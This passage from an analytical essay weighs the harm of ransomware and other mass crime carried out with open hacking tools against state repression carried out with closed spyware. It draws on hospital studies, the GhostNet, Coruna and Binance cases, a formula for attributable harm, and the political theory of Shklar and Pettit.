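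Later research has found stronger evidence of disruption at neighbouring hospitals than of deaths there. A study of California by Abouk and Powell, *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024), found that emergency visits fell at attacked hospitals and rose at others nearby. Straw and colleagues describe another study, in which the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one, though 4.5% would correspond to just one survivor among 22 patients. Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. Both findings can be true, because a crowded emergency department is most dangerous for people arriving by ambulance, who are a small fraction of all patients.

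### Stress, shame and exposed secrets

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, interviewed ransomware victims and the specialists who help them. *The Scourge of Ransomware*, by MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues, sorts the harm into three orders. First-order harm falls on the attacked organisation and its staff, second-order harm on people and organisations that depend on it, and third-order harm on the economy, national security and society. Interviewees described shame and self-blame, lost jobs, strain on family life and serious health problems among staff. Interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. But the financial figures leave out such harm entirely.

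The harm victims suffered depended partly on luck and preparation. For example, according to RUSI's *‘Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted’*, an attack at the start of the school year is worse for a school than one in the holidays. Ransomware can also damage trust in the state. RUSI's *Beyond the Bottom Line* cites a study that found a sharp fall in local people's trust in the government and security agencies after the Düsseldorf attack. Some critics of spyware also worry about loss of trust in the state, but ransomware causes it because the state has failed to protect people rather than because it has spied on them.

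MacColl and colleagues conclude that locked systems usually hurt individuals more than leaked data does, but there are terrible exceptions. In Finland, a hacker stole therapy notes from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients directly, which contributed to one patient's suicide, according to Straw and colleagues. ALPHV published nude photographs of breast cancer patients that it had stolen from an American hospital network. These crimes invaded victims' privacy as deeply as spyware does, and the harm could not be undone.

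### Who bears the cost

Criminals attacked American clinics more often than hospitals between 2016 and 2021, the University of Minnesota reports. Clinics have less money to recover with and often no security staff. When hospitals were attacked, the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals than for urban ones, according to research that Straw and colleagues cite. Diverting an ambulance may delay a city patient by ten minutes and a rural patient by an hour.

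Schools hold sensitive records and seldom have much to spend on security. According to Coker, claimed attacks on education, health care, finance and technology all rose significantly in the third quarter of 2026. Schools are also exposed through their suppliers. In 2024 Matthew Lane, a student in Massachusetts, used stolen login details to copy records on about 60 million pupils from PowerSchool, a company whose software many North American schools use. PowerSchool paid to have the data deleted, but months later extortionists were using it to threaten individual school districts.

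Much less is known about poorer countries. The 59 studies that Straw and colleagues reviewed come from 13 countries, of which only India, Lebanon and South Africa are clearly not rich. The review included only papers in English, which widens the gap. In South Africa, doctors who had lost their hospital's communication systems shared patient information over Gmail and social media, and surgical and kidney patients had the most delayed diagnoses because test results were unavailable. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after the Conti gang, which had attacked the Irish health service a year earlier, disrupted its tax and customs systems. A country with few incident responders and little spare money would probably take longer to recover from the same attack, but there are no good figures to test this.

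### What limits the damage

Backups weaken a gang's main threat, because a victim that can restore its own files does not need to buy a decryption key. It is unclear whether they explain the fall in payments. The rise in recoveries from backups mentioned earlier would fit that explanation, but Sophos's annual surveys show the share of victims restoring from backups falling from about 73% in 2022 to 54% in 2025. One Midwestern clinic could not recover its backups and had already cancelled 50 chemotherapy and dialysis treatments when it hired a negotiator, Karen Sprenger. She told the podcast Tradeoffs that the attackers first demanded $1.5 million on a Friday and accepted $435,000 on Sunday morning. Tradeoffs could not independently confirm her story, but two other negotiators said it was typical. The FBI recommends offline copies that nobody can alter, because intruders otherwise lock the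 backups too, as they did at Change.

Backups can't stop a gang from publishing stolen data, so some gangs no longer lock victims' files and only threaten to publish. The gang CL0P buys a zero-day in widely used business software, copies data from as many organisations as it can before anyone notices, and extorts them all. According to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), nearly a quarter of the victims in its first such campaign, in 2021, probably paid. That earned CL0P tens of millions of dollars, by Coveware's account, from an exploit that reportedly cost a few hundred thousand. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, thinks the method now works much less well. Victims have good reason to refuse, since the payments by Change and PowerSchool did not stop further demands.

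Patching prevents some attacks, but most ransomware cases do not begin with a software flaw, and no victim can patch a zero-day. A second login check would have stopped attackers from logging in with a stolen password at Change Healthcare, but no technical fix reliably protects people from a convincing phone call. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that gangs are phoning senior partners at law firms and tricking them into handing over data from their own laptops, without breaking through a firewall.

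Insurance could make ransomware worse or help limit it. An insurer may pay the ransom when that is cheaper than a long shutdown, and Trent argues that this sustains the ransomware market. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that has no backups. A 2023 RUSI study found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. Many of GuidePoint's clients carry insurance, according to Hinton, and most of them refused to pay in the latest quarter, which is hard to reconcile with insurers routinely paying gangs.

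Falling payment rates have not yet reduced the number of attacks. Gangs' income was flat in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by half, so they earned about a third less per claimed attack. In the terms used earlier, *v* fell, but attacking additional victims still seemed worthwhile, so *c* must either have started well below *v* or have fallen too. Refusing to pay may still reduce attacks if victims do it for long enough. In the meantime, gangs may respond by attacking more organisations, including ones they would once have considered too small.

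Police operations have helped some victims directly. In December 2023 the FBI broke into ALPHV's systems and offered more than 500 victims a tool to unlock their files, which the US Justice Department said saved about $68 million in ransoms. But the gang recovered, and its administrator told partners they could now attack hospitals. By February 2024 health care had become its most common target, according to US agencies, and that month one of its partners brought down Change. The same month, an international operation seized the servers of LockBit, then the largest gang. Chainalysis estimates that ransom payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024. The disappearance of the two gangs probably contributed, though a lower payment rate and fewer very large payments could explain much of the fall.

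Police can do more against fraud by warning victims than by seizing servers. The FBI says Operation Level Up, which warns victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That is a good result for one programme, but victims lost more than 14 times that amount to such scams in 2025 alone.

Arrests depend largely on where the criminal lives. A US court sentenced Lane, the PowerSchool hacker, to four years in prison in 2025. The United States has charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian whom it accuses of running LockBit, and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so a suspect who stays there has little to fear unless the Russian authorities prosecute him.

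## How far does the split between closed repression and open crime hold?

Two cases fit badly with the idea that closed tools lead to the repression of a few people and open tools to crime against many. In October 2026 hackers took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. A government that steals has even less to fear from foreign police than a ransomware suspect who stays in Russia. In the other case, spies watched the Dalai Lama's office with a program that almost anyone could get.

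The table groups known cases by tool and use. Leaked tools appear in the row where they started.

| | Repression | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed tool** | Pegasus on Krzysztof Brejza's phone; Predator on Thanasis Koukakis's phone | EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack; the iPhone exploit kit Coruna against cryptocurrency owners; zero-days bought by the gang CL0P; pirated Cobalt Strike |
| **Open tool** | The remote-control program gh0st RAT in the Dalai Lama's office; the free spyware XploitSPY against activists | Mimikatz, Impacket and AdaptixC2 in ransomware attacks |

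### Repression with cheap tools

In September 2008 Shishir Nagaraja, a Cambridge computer scientist, cleaned malware off the computers of the Dalai Lama's private office in Dharamsala, India, as his colleague Ross Anderson recounted on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Researchers in Canada then traced the malware to its control servers and found a network of at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries (Information Warfare Monitor, *Tracking GhostNet*, 2009).

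The operators first sent an email that seemed relevant to the recipient's work, with a document attached. When the recipient opened the document, it exploited a software flaw and installed gh0st RAT, which let the operators copy files and switch on the microphone and camera. They could then use the victim's contacts and genuine documents to write a convincing email to the next victim. The investigators stressed how unsophisticated this was, but infections lasted 145 days on average, about twice as long as the ten weeks Predator is known to have spent on Koukakis's phone.

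A government was probably responsible. In *The snooping dragon*, Nagaraja and Anderson (2009) blamed agents of a state and warned that a repressive regime's police could use the information, with potentially fatal consequences. Information Warfare Monitor was more cautious because, although the operators used internet accounts on the Chinese island of Hainan, which has a signals intelligence base, they could have been criminals selling secrets or another state using Hainan as cover. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, China denied involvement and nobody found a conclusive link.

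Most of GhostNet's victims were not activists. The published list of selected victims includes 15 computers at Tibetan organisations, about 1% of the network, and many more at embassies and ministries. GhostNet therefore looks like a foreign espionage network that also spied on exiles. Its size fits the price argument, since the operators could add a victim with little more effort than sending an email.

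Attackers kept using the method because it kept working. Paganini's *Gh0st RAT used in targeted attacks against Tibetan activists* describes a later campaign in which attackers sent Tibetan groups the same program inside a Word document. According to the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, Citizen Lab tracked malware attacks on ten civil society groups, five of them Tibetan, over four years. During Syria's civil war, pro-government attackers infected opposition activists' computers with DarkComet, a free remote-control program. Its developer withdrew it in 2012 after learning of these attacks.

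Closed tools sometimes have many victims, as the surveillance of Uyghurs shows. In 2019 Google disclosed that hackers had put iPhone exploits, including a zero-day, on a small set of websites to attack every visitor with a vulnerable phone. Press reports identified Uyghurs as the intended victims. If so, the attackers used expensive exploits against a whole community, presumably because they thought all of it worth watching.

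Free tools also make attacks harder to trace than expensive ones do, so a government that could afford better may still prefer them. Turla's use of Metasploit is one example. Feldstein and Kot describe another, in which a hacking group based in Pakistan downloaded XploitSPY from the code-sharing site GitHub, modified it slightly and used it against officials, soldiers and activists. Some vendors also build closed products from free code. The Italian company GR Sistemi made its Dark Eagle spyware by repackaging an open program called AndroRAT.

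### Closed tools in criminal hands

EternalBlue, the standard example of a government exploit that leaked and was used for crime, is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals because North Korea and Russia carried out the attacks that made it famous.

Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, is better evidence. Taking over an iPhone through a web page usually requires a chain of exploits, one to run code in the browser and others to break out of it and take control of the operating system. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes five complete chains in the kit, made from 23 exploits, for iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

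Google saw three users of the Coruna iPhone exploit kit in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of the kit in highly targeted operations. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals in China were running it on a large number of fake financial websites, which attacked vulnerable iPhones in any location. The program they installed searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account". The security company iVerify called this the first mass exploitation of iPhones it had observed, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026).

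Nobody has established how Coruna changed hands. Google suspects a second-hand market for exploits. iVerify sees similarities to tools built by developers affiliated with the US government, though similar code does not prove a common origin. Later in March, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several attackers had also adopted another iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword.

In January 2024, Apple fixed one of the main browser flaws that Coruna exploits, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. An old exploit is of little use to a spy whose target keeps her phone updated, but a thief can still use it on anyone who has not updated. The exploit's resale price should therefore fall until criminals can afford it, while many phones are still vulnerable. This means the high price of a new exploit protects the public from ordinary criminals only temporarily.

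A closed tool can also serve criminals while an official agency still holds it. *Spying on mexican journalists* (Schili-Galago, 2020) quotes a senior official of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) who alleges that Mexican police sell surveillance technology to drug cartels. According to the DEA, other officials take bribes to spy on people for cartels. A former employee of the vendor Hacking Team said the company could not have known if an agency was working for a cartel, and could not have switched the system off remotely. Employees also described an installation in an abandoned, windowless house in the state of Puebla, where an engineer recognised an official he suspected of links to the Zetas cartel. The state government denied buying anything from Hacking Team.

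These allegations are plausible but poorly documented. American University's *Spyware in the Wrong Hands* also mentions officials reselling police spyware to traffickers, but it may be relying on the same DEA claim. The evidence that cartels wanted such technology is firmer, because an engineer who worked for Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán testified to buying interception equipment for him.

Suspected cartel links can also serve as a pretext for repression. The Record's *Internal documents show Mexican army used spyware against civilians* describes a document in which the military accused Raymundo Ramos, a human rights defender, of having ties to a cartel. The authorities never charged him.

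### A state that steals

*Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Binance's account of the theft, which took nearly five months. It began in June 2026, when an employee downloaded a software tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. In September another employee, an engineer who was looking for a new job, had a video interview with the supposed chief executive of a fake company and downloaded malicious code afterwards. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers, and they began moving money nine days later.

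Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds, which left the thieves with roughly $3.45 billion, about four times what all ransomware gangs together are thought to have earned in 2025. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service both blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and that North Korea rejects the accusation. The analysis firm Chainalysis attributes almost 90% of the cryptocurrency lost to hacks in 2026 to North Korea.

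The table omits the theft because Binance has not published enough about the malicious code to show whether it was closed or open. Nothing in Binance's account required a zero-day; deception, stolen passwords and patience could have been enough. A method like this can spread without any tool leaking. Nagaraja and Anderson predicted in 2009 that criminals would copy this mixture of malware and personal deception from spies: "What Chinese spooks did in 2008, Russian Crooks will do in 2010" (quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Chinese Whispers*, 2009).

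The theft also shows that crime can be as selective as espionage. If the preparation cost $10 million, which is only a guess, the hackers kept about 345 times that amount, even after the freeze. When one victim has that much money, *v* is large enough that a thief could afford almost any closed tool. The price argument therefore implies two kinds of crime: cheap attacks on many people and expensive attacks on a few very rich targets.

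North Korea differs from a ransomware gang more in its position as a state than in its tools. It can pay hackers for months before they earn anything, and no police force can arrest them at home. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so the launderers bear the risk that the money will be frozen.

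### Would repression fall if closed tools disappeared?

A government has many ways besides hacking tools to watch people in its own territory. Greek intelligence had wiretapped Koukakis before anyone infected his phone. Schili-Galago reports that a police intelligence unit in the Mexican state of Veracruz used paid informers, including waiters, shoe shiners and street vendors, to keep files on journalists and activists. The unit also bought surveillance technology, but could have kept spying without it.

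Police can also seize a phone and extract its data. Feldstein and Kot consider extraction at least as intrusive as spyware, since it can recover even deleted files. The best extraction tools are closed too, so they would disappear along with Pegasus, though police could still force some people to reveal their passwords. The owner also knows when police have seized the phone, which ruins an operation meant to identify sources over several months.

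It is often impossible to tell which method led to an arrest. Norzin Wangmo, a Tibetan writer, received a five-year prison sentence after messaging friends about protests in 2008, and her friends said she was tortured. According to *Chain of commands* (Mooney, 2010), nobody knows how Chinese intelligence obtained her messages.

Exiles are harder to reach because their home government cannot seize a phone in Montreal or order a Canadian company to tap it. Zero-click spyware is therefore especially useful for repression abroad. But GhostNet reached Tibetan exiles with email attachments, so living abroad gives little protection by itself, and how careful the target is matters more.

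Suppose an operator sends someone five phishing messages, each with an independent probability *p* of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 67% for a fairly careless person (*p* = 20%) and about 10% for a careful one (*p* = 2%). If zero-click spyware would have worked on both, removing it so that the operator has to rely on phishing prevents about a third of the infections of careless people and nine-tenths of those of careful people.

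These probabilities are invented. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who notices one suspicious message becomes warier of the next. Failed attempts also leave evidence. In 2016 the Mexican journalist Jorge Carrasco received a text message with a link that would have installed Pegasus, and Amnesty's technicians could still identify the attempt four years later. So the calculation probably understates what zero-click tools add.

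Prices also provide some evidence, because a government would be unlikely to pay NSO $6.8 million a year if free software worked as well. But a ministry may have bought Pegasus to catch traffickers, in which case the price is little evidence of how much repression depends on the tool. Corruption can also distort prices. A security analyst told Schili-Galago that foreign vendors' intermediaries often bribe Mexican officials with a percentage of the sale, so an official may have wanted the commission more than the software.

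If closed tools disappeared, governments would probably lose more than half of their secret access to the phones of careful people, and much less of their access to everyone else. Most of the lost access would be to investigative journalists, their sources and organised exiles. Arrests and violence would probably fall by a much smaller proportion, because governments have other sources of information and can choose victims by what people publish or whom they meet.

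Closing down only the best-known companies would achieve less. Feldstein and Kot expect smaller firms and hackers for hire to fill the gap, but they would still be glad if governments such as Egypt's had to use cruder spyware. That seems right, because cruder spyware gives careful people a chance to avoid infection.

If a zero-click tool were made open, phone makers would eventually fix the flaws it exploits. For people who install the updates, this would have much the same effect as removing the tool. Coruna shows that criminals would go on using it against everyone else.

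### Tool, motive and impunity

Three groups used the same hacking kit, Coruna, which makes it the closest thing to an experiment on how much the user matters. The surveillance customer chose specific targets, the suspected spies chose people in one area, and the thieves attacked anyone they could. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws before Google saw any of the groups use the kit, so the surveillance customer was probably not holding back only to protect a zero-day. The groups' different motives probably explain most of the difference in who was harmed. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows what each group paid, and some may have worried more than others about exposing the kit's other secrets.

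The tool has more influence on how many people an attacker can reach and whether caution protects them. With gh0st RAT, spies could cheaply infect over a thousand computers, but each victim had to open something. Pegasus could infect a device without the victim opening anything, but only governments and a few rich criminals could afford it.

The earlier estimate was that public tools account for less than a tenth of ransomware attacks. Most of the rest depends on profit and on countries that do not prosecute the attackers. Spyware abuse depends more on the tool, at least when the victims are careful, but it also requires a government that regards critics as enemies and officials who expect no punishment. Closing or opening tools therefore affects the abilities of attackers and officials more than their motives.

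### What researchers do not see

Researchers look for spyware on activists' phones, and security companies report attacks on the organisations that hire them, so the known cases make the split look sharper than it is. Suppose each combination in the table had 100 real cases, and investigators found half of the cases of closed-tool repression and open-tool crime but only a tenth of the others. Of the 120 cases they found, 100 (83%) would fit the hypothesis, even though the type of tool and its use were unrelated.

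Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, tested part of this bias with 629 reports that security companies published between 2009 and 2018. Only 82 discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. For example, only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, mention civil society, though activists, journalists and similar groups made up 36% of the targets in one of its phishing campaigns. The researchers argue that companies publish reports largely as advertising, and so prefer to cover new techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble potential customers, rather than an activist hacked with an old free program.

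Independent researchers correct some of this, but they have far less money and choose to study civil society, so their reports cannot show how common such attacks are either. Microsoft ranked think tanks and non-governmental organisations as the second most frequent target of state hackers in 2023, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mitigating cyber threats with limited resources*. That suggests a larger problem than the company reports imply, although think tanks also attract ordinary espionage.

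Criminal use of closed tools is hard to detect for other reasons. Someone whose cryptocurrency is stolen may never learn that the thief used an iPhone exploit, and police officers who use closed tools for a cartel have good reason to hide it. But investigators could have missed only so much ransomware that relied on closed tools. Mandiant found public exploit code for every flaw in its 2023 cases, which would be unlikely if gangs often used secret government exploits.

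No similar check exists for repression with open tools. Victims often cannot pay an investigator, the attacks look like ordinary crime, and a company that finds the software has little reason to publish its findings. The real number of cases is probably much higher than the published number, so a ban on commercial spyware would leave more surveillance in place than the known cases suggest.

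## Which pattern of harm is worse?

Judging by the known cases, mass crime almost certainly has more victims than targeted repression, though investigators miss many cases of both. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare alone exposed the data of about 190 million people, while the spyware campaign with the most reliable count reached about 1,400.

The average spyware victim probably suffers more than the average ransomware victim. Most of those 190 million people noticed little or nothing, whereas a government that hacks a reporter has usually singled her out and intends to use what it finds. But some ransomware victims die, and some hacked politicians lose only their privacy.

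Whether to publish a hacking tool or keep it secret depends on the attributable harm, meaning how much harm would change between the two choices, which neither comparison measures.

### A model of attributable harm

Researchers who study the release of AI models call this change marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that an openly released model creates, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper's method starts with a specific threat, such as phishing by a lone criminal. An analyst works out how common the threat already is and how well existing defences work against it, then looks for evidence that the open model makes it worse. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the answer.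 Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this method and found six incomplete. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with such baselines.

The method also works for hacking tools, but it covers only half of the comparison needed here. Kapoor and colleagues list seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks to voice-cloning scams, but not state repression. They do warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. Even so, anyone who counts the harm that opening a tool adds, but not the harm that closing it adds, will be biased towards closing it.

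A simple formula treats both sides alike:

attributable harm = *s*(*Nm* + *I*)

Here *N* is the number of victims in a year, *m* is how badly the average victim suffers, and *I* is the damage to institutions, which hurts people the attacker did not attack directly. The attributable share, *s*, is the fraction of the total harm that depends on whether the tool is closed or open.

*N* should include people harmed indirectly, such as a customer who cannot get her welfare benefits or use her bank account because a server has gone offline. *It's more than just money* (Pattnaik, 2023) traces how one harm triggers another in this way. What MacColl and colleagues call third-order harms, such as lost trust in the police and a public that comes to see cybercrime as normal, belong in *I*.

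Most of these quantities are poorly measured. Britain's National Crime Agency has estimated that under 10% of ransomware victims report the attack to the national fraud-reporting centre, according to MacColl and colleagues. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) lists underreporting and indirect costs among the reasons cyber harm is hard to total, but argues that the wish for perfect figures should not delay better ones. A rough calculation is useful here mainly because it shows which unknown quantities could change the answer.

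### A worked example

Let ransomware stand for mass crime with open tools, and let abusive use of commercial spyware stand for repression with closed ones.

| | Ransomware | Spyware abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 11,000 organisations a year, or four times the 2,760 victims GuidePoint counted in one quarter | 10,000 people targeted a year, based on about 1,400 WhatsApp targets in two months and rounded up for other vendors |
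| Victims (*N*) | 1.1 million, assuming each attack seriously affects 100 people | 3,000, assuming 30% of the targeting is abusive |
| Attributable share (*s*) | 5%, within the earlier range of just below zero to about 25% | 30%, an assumption |
| *s* × *N* | 55,000 | 900 |

The 30% share reflects the earlier judgement that if closed tools were removed, or opened so that phone makers fixed the flaws, governments would lose much of their secret access to careful people's phones but less of their access to everyone else's.

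Let the severity ratio *r* be how many times as much harm the average victim of spyware abuse suffers as the average ransomware victim. If institutions suffer no damage, repression does more attributable harm when 900*r* > 55,000, that is, when *r* is above about 61.

One way to judge whether *r* could be that high is to consider a woman who must choose between suffering the average ransomware victim's harm for certain, perhaps a postponed operation or several weeks of unpaid overtime, and taking a 1 in 61 chance that a hostile government will read everything on her phone. If she has no preference, *r* is 61 for her. A Polish politician might well take the chance, putting *r* below 61, but a Saudi exile with relatives in Riyadh might not.

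Rare catastrophes have a large effect on *r*. If one abusive hack in 100 contributed to a killing or a long prison sentence, and that outcome were 5,000 times as bad as the harm to the average ransomware victim, such cases alone would make *r* at least 50. If the rate were one in 10,000, they would add only 0.5. The public evidence on cases such as Khashoggi's is too limited to choose between these rates.

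The break-even ratio also moves a great deal with the two attributable shares:

| Share of ransomware attributable to open tools | If closed tools account for 10% of spyware abuse | If 30% | If 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 12 | 6 |
| 5% | 183 | 61 | 31 |
| 25% | 917 | 306 | 153 |

If the share for ransomware is zero or below, because defenders gain at least as much from open tools as criminals do, repression is worse at any severity ratio. The figure of 100 people per attack is even less certain than the shares. Using 10 people per attack would divide every ratio in the table by ten, and using 1,000 would multiply every ratio by ten.

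Damage to institutions can reverse the ranking at a much lower severity ratio. Suppose *r* is 20. The 900 attributable victims of spyware abuse then suffer as much as 18,000 ransomware victims, 37,000 short of ransomware's 55,000. Closed tools account for 30% of the institutional damage too, so the total institutional damage must equal the harm to about 123,000 ransomware victims to close the gap. If the average ransomware victim would pay $3,000 to avoid the attack, that damage is worth $370 million a year, or about $10 for each person in Poland. Many Poles would probably pay $10 a year to avoid having a government that hacks the opposition's campaign manager and lets state television broadcast forgeries of his messages.

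Ransomware also damages institutions, but because so little of that damage depends on open tools, it would have to be six times as large as spyware's to count equally under these shares.

### What one more tool changes

The shares in the example describe whole categories of tools. One more published command-and-control framework would account for a much smaller share, since gangs already have several free ones. If it made possible one attack in 1,000, it would add 1,100 victims a year in the example. Keeping it secret would add hardly any repression, because ministries that want to read a reporter's messages buy Pegasus. The developer therefore mainly has to weigh slightly more crime against the benefit to penetration testers. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method is incomplete as a basis for release decisions because it leaves out the benefits of a release.

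The two patterns do trade off against each other when an exploit can silently take over a phone. If a spyware vendor keeps such an exploit closed, and it accounts for 3% of abusive hacking for three years, it harms 270 people. Suppose someone publishes it instead, and thieves rob 50,000 phone owners who have not yet updated, each of whom loses about as much as an average ransomware victim. Secrecy is then worse only if *r* is above 185. But whoever finds the flaw can also report it to the phone's maker, which ends the secret use without giving thieves a working kit. Some thieves would work out the flaw from the fix, but they would probably rob far fewer people.

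A government considering a rule for all such tools cannot just add up the effects of individual tools. If a gang can use either of two free programs and has no other option, removing one program changes nothing, so each has an attributable share of zero, but removing both would stop the gang. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises the related concern that accepting small added risks with each AI model release could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

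A government could restrict open tools, ban commercial spyware, do both, or do neither. So even someone convinced that crime is worse has no reason to tolerate spyware such as Pegasus, unless banning it would somehow help criminals.

### The case that crime is worse

Ransomware kills people, and researchers can estimate how many and which patients are most affected. In an early draft of the hospital study, Neprash and colleagues found that the death rate among patients already in hospital when an attack began rose by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points overall, but by 2.2 to 2.3 points among Black patients. Other research on overcrowded hospitals has found similar disparities. The draft also reported a larger effect when attacks led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care.

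People hurt by crime often have little to fall back on. A rural clinic may have no security staff and no nearby hospital to take its patients. A reporter whose phone has been hacked may at least have help from an employer, a lawyer and Citizen Lab, and newspapers will probably write about her. Most people whose test results arrived too late get no coverage, so public attention is a poor guide to which group suffers more, although the village organisers and activists' relatives whom governments hack are also overlooked.

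Mass crime can halt a country's economy. An official of a developing country told MacColl and colleagues that imports and exports stopped and fruit rotted at the docks during a long ransomware attack on the country's customs system. Most people in a poor country have few savings to live on while their government restores its computers.

All this is a strong argument for spending more on hospital security and on police work against gangs, but a much weaker one for closing tools. The published estimate of 69 to 76 deaths covers six years of Medicare patients. If 5% of ransomware depends on open tools, about four of those deaths are attributable to them. The full number must be higher, but even ten times as many would be about seven a year. Whether that outweighs the harm from closed tools depends on how much of that harm a count of victims misses.

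### The case that repression is worse

Journalists, courts and opposition parties limit many other harms, including those from ransomware. After a ransomware attack, the Irish health service commissioned and published a review that exposed its own failures. A health service that expects no questions from reporters or parliament has less reason to publish such a review. If it keeps the review secret, a government that can read reporters' phones can find an official who tries to leak it.

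Because critics correct so many kinds of failure, weakening them even slightly can do a lot of harm. Suppose public criticism prevents 10% of the harm a government's mistakes would otherwise do, and spying on critics makes criticism a tenth less effective. The government's mistakes then do about 1% more harm across health care, policing, road safety and everything else it runs. In a reasonably large country, that extra harm could easily exceed the suffering of a few hundred people whose phones were hacked.

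A ransomware victim can also call the police without fearing them, while a victim of state spyware may have to complain to the agency that infected her phone, or to prosecutors who answer to the same ministers. This is a difference in kind, but not an absolute one. Spyware cases can end in convictions, as they did in Greece, and ransomware attackers in Russia seldom go to prison.

It is harder to show that hacking a few hundred phones disables a country's critics. It did not in Poland, where journalists reported the scandal, a Senate committee investigated it while Law and Justice was still in power, and the party lost office in 2023. Perhaps some stories about that government never appeared because sources kept quiet, but nobody can count them. Anyone who puts a large value on *I* for this reason is relying on a plausible mechanism and indirect evidence, such as the lasting distrust in areas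 where the East German Stasi had many informers.

Criminals undermine institutions too. People near Düsseldorf lost trust in the government after the hospital attack there, and RUSI considers it reasonable to expect the state to protect essential services from organised crime. But lost trust after a criminal attack can lead to improvement, because voters can replace a government that neglected its hospitals with one that spends more on them. Surveillance of the opposition makes it harder for voters to replace a government.

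A tougher objection is that crime and repression sometimes involve the same people. MacColl and colleagues describe reports that the FSB, Russia's security service, tasked the gang behind Conti, the ransomware used against the Irish hospitals, with collecting intelligence on researchers at Bellingcat. Bellingcat is an investigative organisation that has often embarrassed the Kremlin. The United States Treasury has also suggested that the FSB directed a leader of another gang, Evil Corp, to spy for it. A state that shelters criminals can use their skills and access, then deny responsibility. Free tools that strengthen such gangs may therefore add to repression as well as crime. This overlap is a reason to be less confident in the worked example's neat division, but we don't know how often it happens, so we can't say how much the ranking should change.

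### State cruelty and domination

The political theorist Judith Shklar gave philosophical reasons for fearing the state in particular. *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear* (Douglass, 2023) explains that her "liberalism of fear" treats cruelty and the fear it inspires as the greatest evil. The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job* describes her political project as ending the "systematic fear" that people feel when they expect cruelty from institutions. A gang may be crueller than a policeman, but the policeman is harder to hide from because he has prisons, colleagues in every town and the law on his side.

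A reasonable interpretation of Shklar's view is that a state's power to frighten people is unusually large, and that an estimate of *I* should reflect it. This raises the estimate of harm from repression by an amount that varies with the country. For example, the Saudi government's critics fear murder, while Brejza had to fear a smear campaign. It is much harder to believe that state cruelty takes absolute priority over every other evil, because preventing one cruel act by an official would then justify any number of deaths in hospitals.

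Shklar also wrote about passive injustice, the failure to stop a wrong one could have stopped. Douglass argues against treating her book on injustice as merely an application of the liberalism of fear. This matters because a government can commit passive injustice without terrorising anybody, by leaving its hospitals undefended or refusing to arrest the gangs on its territory. Her work therefore gives some support to people who think crime is worse, or at least to those who blame governments for it.

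According to a passage reproduced in the blog post *Judith Shklar* (2006), people feel free when the government "does not, indeed cannot, terrorize us". By this standard, a government must be unable to terrorize people, not merely choose not to. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom on a similar requirement. In a definition quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*, he says that one agent dominates another by having "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". The agent need not use this power, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

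If domination is itself a harm, spyware harms far more people than a count of infected phones would show. A ministry with a Pegasus licence and no judicial oversight dominates every journalist it could hack, including those it leaves alone, because their safety depends on the minister's goodwill.

However, domination alone does not show which pattern is worse. A gang that can shut down a hospital whenever it likes, from a country that will not prosecute it, can also interfere arbitrarily with the patients. If everyone a ministry could hack counts as dominated, so does everyone whose hospital runs on old software, and there are far more of them. The cases differ in what victims can do to escape. A hospital can reduce the gang's power with backups and better passwords, and can ask the state for help. A reporter can reduce the ministry's power a little by being careful, but a zero-click infection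 can succeed even if she makes no mistake, and she cannot ask the ministry to protect her from its own hacking.

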